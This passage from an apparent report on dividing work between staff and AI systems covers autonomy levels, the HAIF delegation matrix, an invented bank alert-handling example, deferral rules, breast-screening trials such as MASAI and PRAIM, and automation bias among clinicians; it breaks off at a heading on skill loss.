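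The classification is still changing. An EASA paper for a September conference of aviation authorities lists a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with a user and no link to decisions (EASA, 2026). In June, the agency published a proposed third issue of the concept paper that extends the guidance to Level 3, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

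The binding rules are further off. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and still described them as a proposal in September 2026. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each branch of aviation. The guidance already has some force, though, because EASA has applied its earlier concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions (requirements written for a particular product).

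### A procedure for choosing levels

An organisation should first split the work until each function has one main kind of output and one main kind of error. "Handle the appointment" is too broad if it covers both choosing a date and deciding whether the patient needs one. People who do the work should then rate each function on five points:

- **Consequence of error.** How much harm follows if the output is wrong and nobody notices?
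- **Reversibility.** Can someone undo the result, and will anyone find out in time to do so?
- **Time available.** How long does a person have to understand the case before somebody or something must act?
- **Ease of checking.** Can a person verify the output without repeating the whole task?
- **Demonstrated performance.** How well has this system done this function on cases like the organisation's own?

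Five levels are enough for the example below, and most organisations don't need ten. Staff may do the function alone ("staff only"), or the AI system may propose something for a person to decide on ("propose"). At the other three levels, the system acts on approval, acts unless stopped, or acts and reports afterwards.

A function should have a low level of autonomy if its errors could be severe or irreversible, and can have a higher one if its output is easy to check and the system has a good record. A very short deadline can make human approval impossible, however serious the decision is. The organisation should then look for a safe, temporary action that the system can take alone while a person reviews the case. This way of weighing the ratings is a matter of judgement, and nobody has tested it as a formula.

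Research suggests starting with AI that helps people understand events by combining large and varied sets of data. The National Academies conclude that this is where AI is most useful and least likely to leave people unaware of what is happening. Recommendations can also help if people can easily see the basis for them, but they may bias the decision. According to EASA, a tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need approval if staff rely on them in safety-related work without that verification.

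### The HAIF delegation matrix

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, offers a more mechanical method. His Human-AI Integration Framework rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI system has done that type of task. A matrix then gives a default tier:

| Definition, ease of checking, demonstrated capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
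|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low definition or low ease of checking | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven capability | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

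In Tier 1, the AI system supports a person who does the work. In Tier 2, it produces the output and a person reviews all of it before use. In Tier 3, staff check only a sample, starting at 20% for a team with no record of past errors. In Tier 4, the system works within set limits, and staff handle exceptions and audit periodically. A task moves up only after several cycles of good results, but any team member can move it down at once.

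Bara acknowledges that nobody has fully evaluated the framework empirically, and describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates. He demonstrates it on an invented software team of six people.

The matrix also has gaps, because seven of the 36 possible combinations of the inputs other than consequence fit no row. For example, no row covers a well-defined, easily checked task on which the system's capability is still emerging. The demonstration doesn't always follow the matrix either. Every row that covers emerging capability bars AI when the consequence is high, but the invented team gives Tier 1 to a database script with those ratings. A bank could still use the matrix to start a discussion, and it would at least have to rate every task.

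### A bank's money-laundering alerts, worked through

Suppose a US bank has monitoring software that raises 1,000 alerts a month about possible money laundering. An analyst closes each alert or passes it to an investigator. The compliance officer then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities, which a bank generally has to do within 30 days of detecting the facts. The bank wants an AI agent to do some of this work and has tested one on 1,000 past alerts, 50 of which the bank's investigators had judged suspicious. The bank, the ratings and all the test results are invented.

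| Function | Consequence of error | Reversible? | Time available | Ease of checking | Test result | Level chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect account records | Medium | Yes | Days | Easy | Complete for 985 of 1,000 alerts | Act and report |
| Summarise the pattern | Medium | Yes | Days | Medium | Serious error in 40 of 1,000 | Propose |
| Pass an alert to an investigator | Low | Yes | Days | Easy | Passed on 46 of 50 suspicious alerts and 150 of 950 harmless ones | Act and report |
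| Close an alert | High | Only if someone looks again | Days | Hard | Would close 4 of 50 suspicious alerts | Propose |
| Hold an outgoing payment | Medium | Yes, for a few hours | Seconds | Medium | 30 of 40 holds justified | Act and report; staff review within an hour |
| Decide whether to file a report | High | No | Up to 30 days | Hard | No reliable result | Staff only |
| Draft the report | High if the error survives | Until filing | Days | Medium | Factual error in 10 of 100 drafts | Propose |
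| Submit the report | High | No | Hours | Easy | No failure in 200 trial submissions | Act on approval |

The agent collects records by itself because a missing document does limited harm at that stage, and the analyst can compare the file with a list of expected sources. But 4% of its summaries contain a serious error, so the analyst treats each one as a proposal. Each summary includes links to the underlying transactions.

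Wrongly closing an alert is harder to catch than wrongly passing one on. An investigator who receives a harmless alert loses some time but sees the agent's mistake, whereas a suspicious alert that the agent closes never reaches an investigator.

Sampling would miss most such cases. Based on the test figures, the agent would close 804 alerts a month, including four suspicious ones. If staff checked a random 20%, they would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of missing all four. The bank could see a clean sample in the first month and conclude that the agent was safe. An analyst therefore decides on every closure.

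The agent holds payments by itself because the money would be gone before anyone could approve the hold. This example assumes that the bank's terms allow a short hold. A wrong hold may delay someone's house purchase, so a member of staff reviews each hold within an hour and can release the money.

The compliance officer alone decides whether to file a report, and she has time to think about it. The agent doesn't recommend an answer, because this bank can't establish how often its recommendations would have been right. Banks seldom learn what the authorities made of a report. The agent does draft the report, because the officer can check each sentence against the file. Submitting it is routine, but the bank can't take a report back, so the agent sends it only after she approves the final version. Current US guidance on model risk excludes AI agents, so the bank would have to justify all these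 levels of autonomy itself.

Bara's matrix would set a different level of autonomy for two of these functions. Closing an alert is hard to check and has serious consequences, so under the matrix the agent could not even propose a closure. That may be the better choice if analysts tend to accept wrong proposals, which the bank should test. Holding a payment would fall into Tier 2 if the bank rated the task as well defined, moderately easy to check and established. Because the matrix does not take into account the time available, a person would then have to review each hold before it took effect, even though the money would have left by then.

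### Whether levels hide how people and software depend on each other

The eight functions in the bank's table are less separate than they look. An analyst has full authority to close an alert, but she decides from a file that the agent has put together. In the test, 15 of 1,000 files lacked a document. If a missing document showed who owned a company, her authority would offer little protection.

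Researchers have criticised levels of autonomy on similar grounds for more than 20 years. The National Academies cite Dekker and Woods (2002), Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) and the Defense Science Board (2012), which advises the US Department of Defense. In the committee's summary, critics object that the scales lack scientific grounding, are of little use, assume a fixed division of work, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The last objection is the most serious for the bank. When an agent takes over collecting records, the rest of the analyst's job changes too. She no longer reads the statements in which she used to notice odd details, and she now has to find out what the agent left out.

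David Kaber and Mica Endsley, two human-factors researchers, defended the use of levels of autonomy in separate papers in 2018. According to the National Academies, they argue that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing the ways people and machines can share control. Researchers can vary the level in an experiment and measure the effect on people's workload, awareness and performance. Levels can also change from moment to moment, so they need not describe a fixed division of control. And designers can't avoid decisions about levels, because every automated system divides control in some way.

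The committee, which Endsley chaired, wrote that these replies refute the criticism. They answer the charges that levels are useless and fixed, but are less convincing on interdependence, since a bank can set a sensible level of autonomy for every function and still not know what the analyst needs from the agent.

Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, give a practical reason not to rely on levels alone. They found that frameworks based on levels describe general modes of collaboration instead of concrete requirements. They collected 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 sources, including NASA and aviation standards, and sorted them into six categories, among them sharing information, coordinating control and supporting decisions. These categories then covered 412 of 448 requirements from other sources.

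The bank can keep its levels and add requirements of this kind to each function. The agent would have to list the sources it searched and those it could not reach, and tell the analyst when it had too little information to make a proposal. The analyst would need a way to order another search. These requirements make the dependence visible, and staff can test whether the agent meets them.

If the level of autonomy can change during the work, the team also depends on everyone knowing which level currently applies. Researchers distinguish adaptive automation, where the system changes the level, from adaptable automation, where the person does. A review by Calhoun (2021), cited by the National Academies, found only a few studies comparing the two, and these generally favoured adaptable automation for workload, performance and users' preference. However, with adaptable automation a person may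 be too busy to change the level when she most needs to.

### When a person must take over quickly

An intermediate level of autonomy, where the system does the routine work and a person is ready to step in, is hazardous when safety depends on that person stepping in within seconds. After a long period with little to do, they have to notice the problem, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out.

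The National Academies describe a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while it works well but makes people more dependent on it, so performance may be worse when it fails. High reliability adds to the problem. If a system needs human intervention in an emergency once in 10,000 hours (an invented rate), someone who supervises it for 2,000 hours a year will face one real emergency every five years on average. She will reasonably expect nothing to happen and will probably turn to other work.

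Experiments show that people keep a better grasp of events at intermediate levels of automation than under full automation, but according to the National Academies, the improvement is generally too small to overcome the problem of people losing track of events. A fully automatic system that can reach a safe state by itself doesn't need anyone to take over in time. A system at an intermediate level may depend on someone taking over while also making that person less ready to do so.

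In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the one operator on board to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

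The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named the actual operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Even with a ban on phones, the operator would have had the job of an SAE Level 2 driver, who must watch constantly and act without being asked, in a car where she seldom had to intervene.

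The US Air Force uses the opposite arrangement with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The pilot flies, and the system takes control only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies report that it has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. Here, the team member that can react fastest handles the task with the shortest deadline.

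Before an organisation relies on a staff member to take over from an AI system, it should measure how long they need to do so while doing their usual work, and compare that with the time available. Suppose the bank set its agent to "act unless stopped" and gave an analyst 30 seconds to stop a suspicious payment, but the analyst needed four minutes to open the file and understand it. The analyst could not realistically review the payment in time to stop it. If the agent held the payment first, the analyst would have time to review it.

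## Dividing cases between staff and the AI system

A level of autonomy covers a whole function, but some cases within that function are much easier than others. The hypothetical hospital might let its software clear an obviously healthy scan but still want a radiologist to look at a doubtful one. The hospital therefore needs a routing rule that assigns each case to the AI system, a member of staff or both.

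The best evidence on dividing cases between staff and AI comes from breast screening. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, most organised programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, a consensus discussion usually settles whether to call the woman back. Most of this work goes into images of healthy women, so researchers have tried several ways of giving part of it to AI.

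### The main routing patterns

In the simplest pattern, the AI system advises on every case and staff still decide each one. Staff review as many cases as before, and any gain in accuracy depends on how well they resolve disagreements with the software. The UK's GEMINI study limited the advice to cancers that staff might have missed. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, people first read every mammogram without seeing the AI system's output. If they decided against a recall but the AI system recommended one, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram again with the suspicious area marked.

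An AI system can also sort cases by urgency. Staff still read every case, but they start with the highest scores. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a service for disadvantaged patients that used Mirai, a free model that estimates breast cancer risk, to speed up the evaluation of women at highest risk. However, a cancer with a low score waits longer. If the list grows faster than staff can read it, they may never read the lowest-scored cases, and the service will in effect be using AI to clear cases without having decided to do so.

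A service can have the AI system clear low-risk cases. The system scores each case, files those below a cut-off as normal, and passes the rest to staff. As with the bank's alerts, a wrong clearance stays hidden unless the service audits the cleared cases. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* describes this approach for chest X-rays.

Where two people normally read each case, the AI system can replace one of them. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist and an AI system found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled 4% fewer women (cited in Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In another comparison, reported by the Radiological Society of North America, replacing the second reader cut the workload by 48.7% but lowered sensitivity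 by 1.5%.

In the last pattern, the AI system decides the cases it can classify with high confidence and refers the others to staff. In a version also covered in RSNA's report, the AI system cleared low-risk cases, recalled high-risk ones and left the middle group to people, which cut the workload by 49.7% and slightly improved detection. Replacing one reader saved almost the same amount of work and kept a person on every case, whereas in this pattern many cases get no human review. Under California's rule on denials, an insurer could let the AI system approve requests this way but not deny them.

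### The cost rule for deferral

An AI system should defer a case to a person when the expected cost of its own error is greater than the cost of deferring, which is the expected cost of the person's error plus the cost of the review. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring as *α* + *β* if the expert is wrong and *β* if the expert is right, where *α* is the cost of an error and *β* is the cost of consulting the expert.

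Suppose the hospital counts a false alarm as 1 unit, a missed cancer as 100 and a radiologist's review as 0.5. Its radiologists find 85% of cancers and clear 95% of healthy scans. The software would clear a scan that has a 1% chance of showing cancer.

- If the software clears it, the expected cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1.00.
- If a radiologist reads it, she has a 15% chance of missing a cancer and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a healthy scan. Her expected error cost is 0.01 × 0.15 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 1, or about 0.20. Adding the review makes 0.70.

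The software should therefore defer this scan. It should clear a scan with a 0.5% chance of cancer, because the expected loss is 0.50 from clearing it and about 0.62 from a review. The two options have the same expected loss when the chance of cancer is about 0.65%.

If radiologists became scarcer and the hospital gave each review a weight of 1 unit, the break-even point would rise to about 1.2%. More patients with cancer would then have scans that no radiologist read, and the hospital could see which change in weight had caused this. Many services instead set the cut-off according to workload. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists a simulation in which researchers chose a cut-off in advance that would exclude about half of all examinations. This kind of target still implies a weight for missed cancers, though nobody has to state it.

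The rule also requires accurate risk estimates for local patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system in England's National Health Service. When the system ran at 12 sites without affecting care, the data differed enough from the earlier data that the cut-offs needed resetting.

### Confidence thresholds and learned deferral

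Deferral usually relies on a confidence threshold. The AI system hands over any case where its own chance of error exceeds a fixed limit. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces this idea to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970, which applied the same penalty to every case the system left undecided. A threshold doesn't account for whether the person will do better with the case.

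In this invented example, all errors are equally bad, the burden of a review equals that of 3 errors per 100 scans, and the threshold is a 10% chance of error.

| | Scans of badly scarred lungs | Scans of patients whose history the radiologist knows |
|---|---|---|
| AI system wrong | 20 in 100 | 8 in 100 |
| Radiologist wrong | 19 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Radiologist's errors plus review cost | 22 | 4 |
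| Confidence threshold | Defer | AI system decides |
| Cost rule | AI system decides | Defer |

Under the threshold, the radiologist receives the scans on which she is hardly better than the software, but not the ones on which she could prevent most of its errors. A sensible hospital would order a different test for the scarred lungs, since neither she nor the software reads them well. People often have information that the software lacks. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) points out that an expert may therefore outperform even the best classifier that could be built from the software's data.

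Learned deferral trains the rule for dividing cases on the person's record as well as the software's. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A system that sorts scans gives each one a score for "cancer", "healthy" and "defer", and chooses the option with the highest score. Training rewards the system for a high score on the true answer, and for a high "defer" score only on cases that the expert got right, so it gradually learns which kinds of case the expert handles well.

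The number of errors makes a poor training target, because small adjustments to the model usually leave it unchanged. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is "consistent" if the rule that minimises it also minimises the measure it replaces, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Much of the research on learned deferral is about finding consistent surrogates.

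A hospital that buys finished software usually can't retrain it, but it could still use what *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) calls the two-stage approach, in which the predictor stays fixed and only the deferral rule is learned. The hospital would need past cases with a known answer and a radiologist's unaided decision on each. These are expensive to collect, and according to the same paper, earlier methods generally don't try to limit how often they consult experts during training. The rule is also fitted to particular radiologists, so it may route cases badly after an experienced one leaves. Both of the large screening studies described below used fixed cut-offs rather than learned deferral.

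### An invented service with 10,000 cases a month

Suppose a screening service handles 10,000 cases a month, of which 100 are true. Staff have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, so they find 85 true cases and raise 495 false alarms. The service then lets an AI system clear 6,000 cases, three of which are true.

The other 4,000 cases contain 97 true ones, and staff find about 82 of them at the same sensitivity. The service now reads 60% fewer cases but finds between two and three fewer true ones a month, because staff would have found most of the three that the AI system cleared. To find 85 again, staff would need a sensitivity of 87.6% on these 97.

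The service could use some of the saved time for a second reading. If the two readers' errors are independent, both miss a true case 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), so together they find about 95 of the 97. That takes 8,000 readings. The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming the service recalls a patient if either reader flags the case.

| Arrangement | Cases no person reads | Readings by staff | True cases found | False alarms |
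|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read everything once | 0 | 10,000 | 85 | 495 |
| AI clears 6,000; staff read the rest once | 6,000 | 4,000 | 82 | 195 |
| AI clears 6,000; staff read the rest twice | 6,000 | 8,000 | 95 | 381 |
| Staff read 6,000 low-risk cases once and the rest twice | 0 | 14,000 | 97 | 680 |
| Staff read everything twice | 0 | 20,000 | 98 | 965 |

In the fourth row, the AI system decides how many people read each case but clears no case by itself. The service saves 6,000 readings compared with full double reading and loses less than one true case. But the figures in the last three rows are too optimistic, because two readers' errors are rarely independent.

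Two people looking at the same image can both miss a cancer because it doesn't show. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 women whose cancers were found after a clear result. In 82 cases (68.9%), the radiologists still found nothing abnormal. Germany's screening programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

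Suppose that nobody can detect ten of the 97 true cases in the invented service. A single reader still finds 82, all among the 87 detectable cases. Two readers together find about 87 rather than 95, even if their errors on the detectable cases are independent. The 4,000 extra readings add between four and five true cases instead of 12.

Replacing the second reader with an AI system doesn't remove the problem, because the system works from the same image and may also have learned from people's judgements. The software in the German study below, for example, was trained partly on radiologists' reports and annotations.

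The benefit of clearing cases also depends on true cases being rare. In the invented service, one in 2,000 cleared cases is true. The share of chest X-rays with disease ranges from 1% to 20%. If 20% of the service's cases were true and the AI system were just as accurate, about one in 82 cleared cases would be true.

### Sweden's MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on routing comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence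 model*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

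| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. The ratio of the AI group's interval cancer rate to the other group's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if it raised the rate by less than 20%, and the upper end of the interval was below that limit.

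The trial therefore makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it doesn't establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The improvement in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the woman. The expert panel thinks most of the gain is real, because the extra cancers were mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

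MASAI can't show whether AI could safely clear mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist read each of them. It also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks on the images. Gommers told reporters that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

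Norwegian data suggest how much the single reader may have mattered. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. A service that cleared every mammogram with a lower score would have missed the other 12.9%, or 6.5% with a newer version of the software. A service would presumably choose a lower cut-off, but it would have to recheck it after each update.

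### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM was larger than MASAI but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI support. The viewer tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as "normal". If a radiologist saw nothing wrong in an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, the viewer's "safety net" showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

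Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening with the viewer found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the viewer and 38.3 without it. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 safety-net alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer.

These rates depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis plan. The adjustment gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Before it was applied, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), and the gap in detection was smaller (6.4 against 6.0). A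 check with a placebo in place of the AI system found almost no effect, as expected, though with a wide margin of error. The adjustment may well be sound, but MASAI didn't need one. The paper also lists the software's maker, Vara, among its authors' affiliations.

PRAIM gives more direct evidence than MASAI on whether the AI system could clear examinations without a radiologist, because it recorded what radiologists found among the examinations tagged "normal". In the AI group, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 such examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. Where neither radiologist used the viewer, they found 25 in 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The rate may have been lower in the AI group because the tag made radiologists less careful, but chance or the way radiologists chose their viewer could also explain the difference.

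Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read, with detection still 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15.0% lower. If the tag did make radiologists less careful, this calculation understates the loss from leaving those examinations unread. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers among them instead of 20. Even 36 is small compared with the estimated gain of one cancer per 1,000 women, or about 260 in a group of that size.

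This scenario's weakness is that it is hypothetical. Two radiologists actually read each tagged examination, and the calculation assumes that they would read the remaining ones the same way if they saw only those. PRAIM's published results also don't include interval cancers, which need two to three years of follow-up.

### Tests of clearance without a reader

A Spanish study published in March 2026 tested clearance more directly (reported in Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). It compared standard double reading with a strategy in which the AI system cleared low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with its support. Among 31,301 women, the AI strategy cut the reading workload by 63.6%, but raised recalls from 4.8% to 5.5% and detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. For every 10,000 women, that means ten more cancers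 found and 70 more recalls.

The total combines two opposite effects. The AI system may have cleared some mammograms showing cancers that radiologists would have found, but its support helped them find other cancers in the mammograms they did read. Radiologists might have found even more with the same support if they had read every mammogram.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, offer a way to separate the two effects. They applied Mirai's risk scores to 114,229 past mammograms from one US health system, including 864 from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. For each cut-off, they counted the cancers Mirai would have cleared and subtracted those radiologists had missed anyway. They then gave credit for cancers radiologists had missed but might find when reading fewer, riskier cases.

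| | Clearing scores up to 0.20 | Clearing scores up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms cleared | 75% | 36% |
| Cancers cleared | 223 | 49 |
| Of those, cancers that radiologists had found | 141 | 30 |
| Net loss if radiologists find 10% of their earlier misses among the rest | 134 | 17 |
| Net loss if they find 30% | 121 | None |

The lower cut-off looks safe only if radiologists improve enough, and Bernstein and colleagues stress that the percentages are hypothetical. In the invented service, staff would have to find about 18% of the true cases they would otherwise miss among the 4,000. Nobody can tell from past data whether they would, because staff then read a different mix of cases.

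### How routing changes the cases staff see

In the invented service, true cases make up 1% of all cases but 2.4% of those that reach staff after the AI system has cleared 6,000. Bernstein and colleagues cite research in which readers flag more images as abnormal when disease is more common. Staff may therefore find more true cases and also recall more healthy people. Knowing that the AI system did not clear a case may have the same effect.

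The remaining healthy cases are also harder to read, because the AI system has removed the most obviously normal ones. In the US data, radiologists had recalled 6.8% of healthy women with scores up to 0.20 and 11.9% of those with higher scores. Cancers with high scores were easier to detect. Radiologists had found 90% of them, compared with 63% of cancers with low scores.

This can mislead a manager who compares results before and after the change. If the same radiologists had read only the higher-scored mammograms and made the same decisions, their sensitivity would have appeared to rise from 83% to 90% and their specificity to fall from 92% to 88%. To find out whether staff performance has changed, the service has to compare current results with earlier results from the same staff on cases with similar scores. The estimate of 195 false alarms in the invented service is probably too low,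 because it assumed that staff would correctly clear 95% of healthy people in any group of cases, including those with higher scores.

When the AI system takes both the obvious low-risk cases and the obvious high-risk ones, staff are left with the doubtful cases in between. They see few clearly normal or abnormal cases to compare the doubtful ones with, which may affect their skills over time.

Harder cases also take longer. Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. By those averages, the examinations tagged "normal" made up 59% of the AI group's cases but only about 46% of the reading time. If a service no longer had radiologists read those cases and cut reading hours by 59%, its radiologists would have about a quarter less time for each remaining case than before.

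## Keeping staff judgement independent and skilled

However a hospital divides its cases, it sends some to the radiologist because it wants her judgement. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about automated industrial processes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a person's judgement may be weakest when it matters most. As the National Academies summarise her argument, more advanced automation makes people's contribution more crucial but gives them less practice. When they do have to take over, the work is likely to be heavy and difficult.

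Reviewers can lose skill through disuse, as Bainbridge warned. They can also become less vigilant because errors are rare, or accept wrong advice on a case they would have judged correctly alone. Researchers have tested the last of these most directly, mainly with doctors.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how far radiologists follow incorrect AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but was actually simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

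*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on false alarms. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with an AI system's marks and once without. The right-hand columns show how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI system's finding was a false alarm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, with AI's false alarm |
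|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. A clinic shouldn't expect effects of this size. In the main mammography set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong and no patient was at risk, and each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings. Dratsch and colleagues also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so their results don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below it.

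Wrong advice from a language model has a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for a randomly chosen half of the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

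Doctors with the altered advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

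An AI system can also mislead people by marking nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of cancers that the AI system had missed. Readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% unaided and 39% with AI support, and with support they looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. The study had only ten readers, and its test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see. But it suggests that the radiologist at the invented hospital may treat a scan without outlines as cleared by the software.

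People may follow bad advice from a colleague as readily as bad advice from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. This is another reason for two reviewers to judge separately.

### Errors too rare to expect

According to the National Academies, people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and outside the centre of their vision. A good AI system's errors are rare by definition, and a plausible error is also inconspicuous. The experiments with planted errors don't test vigilance under these conditions, because at least 30% of the advice in their main test cases was wrong.

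Suppose an insurance company's AI system assesses claims and makes one error in every 100. A claims assessor reviews 80 of its decisions a day, so she meets 0.8 errors a day on average. On about 45% of days (0.99⁸⁰) there is no error to find. Over a month of 20 working days she reviews 1,600 decisions, of which 16 are wrong. (All the figures for this insurer are invented.)

If the assessor catches 75% of the errors, she corrects 12 decisions in an average month. If her attention slips and she catches only half, she corrects eight. Her manager can't easily tell the difference, because an assessor who still caught 75% would make eight or fewer corrections in about 15% of months by chance. And since nobody has counted the errors she missed, the manager can't tell whether a fall from 12 corrections to eight means that she is missing more errors or that the software is making fewer.

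Organisations often automate a task so that staff can do other work, but the National Academies report that people with competing tasks are more likely to stop overseeing the automation. For example, an assessor who answers customers' calls between decisions has a good reason to hurry through a queue in which 99 of 100 decisions need no change.

### Losing skill through disuse

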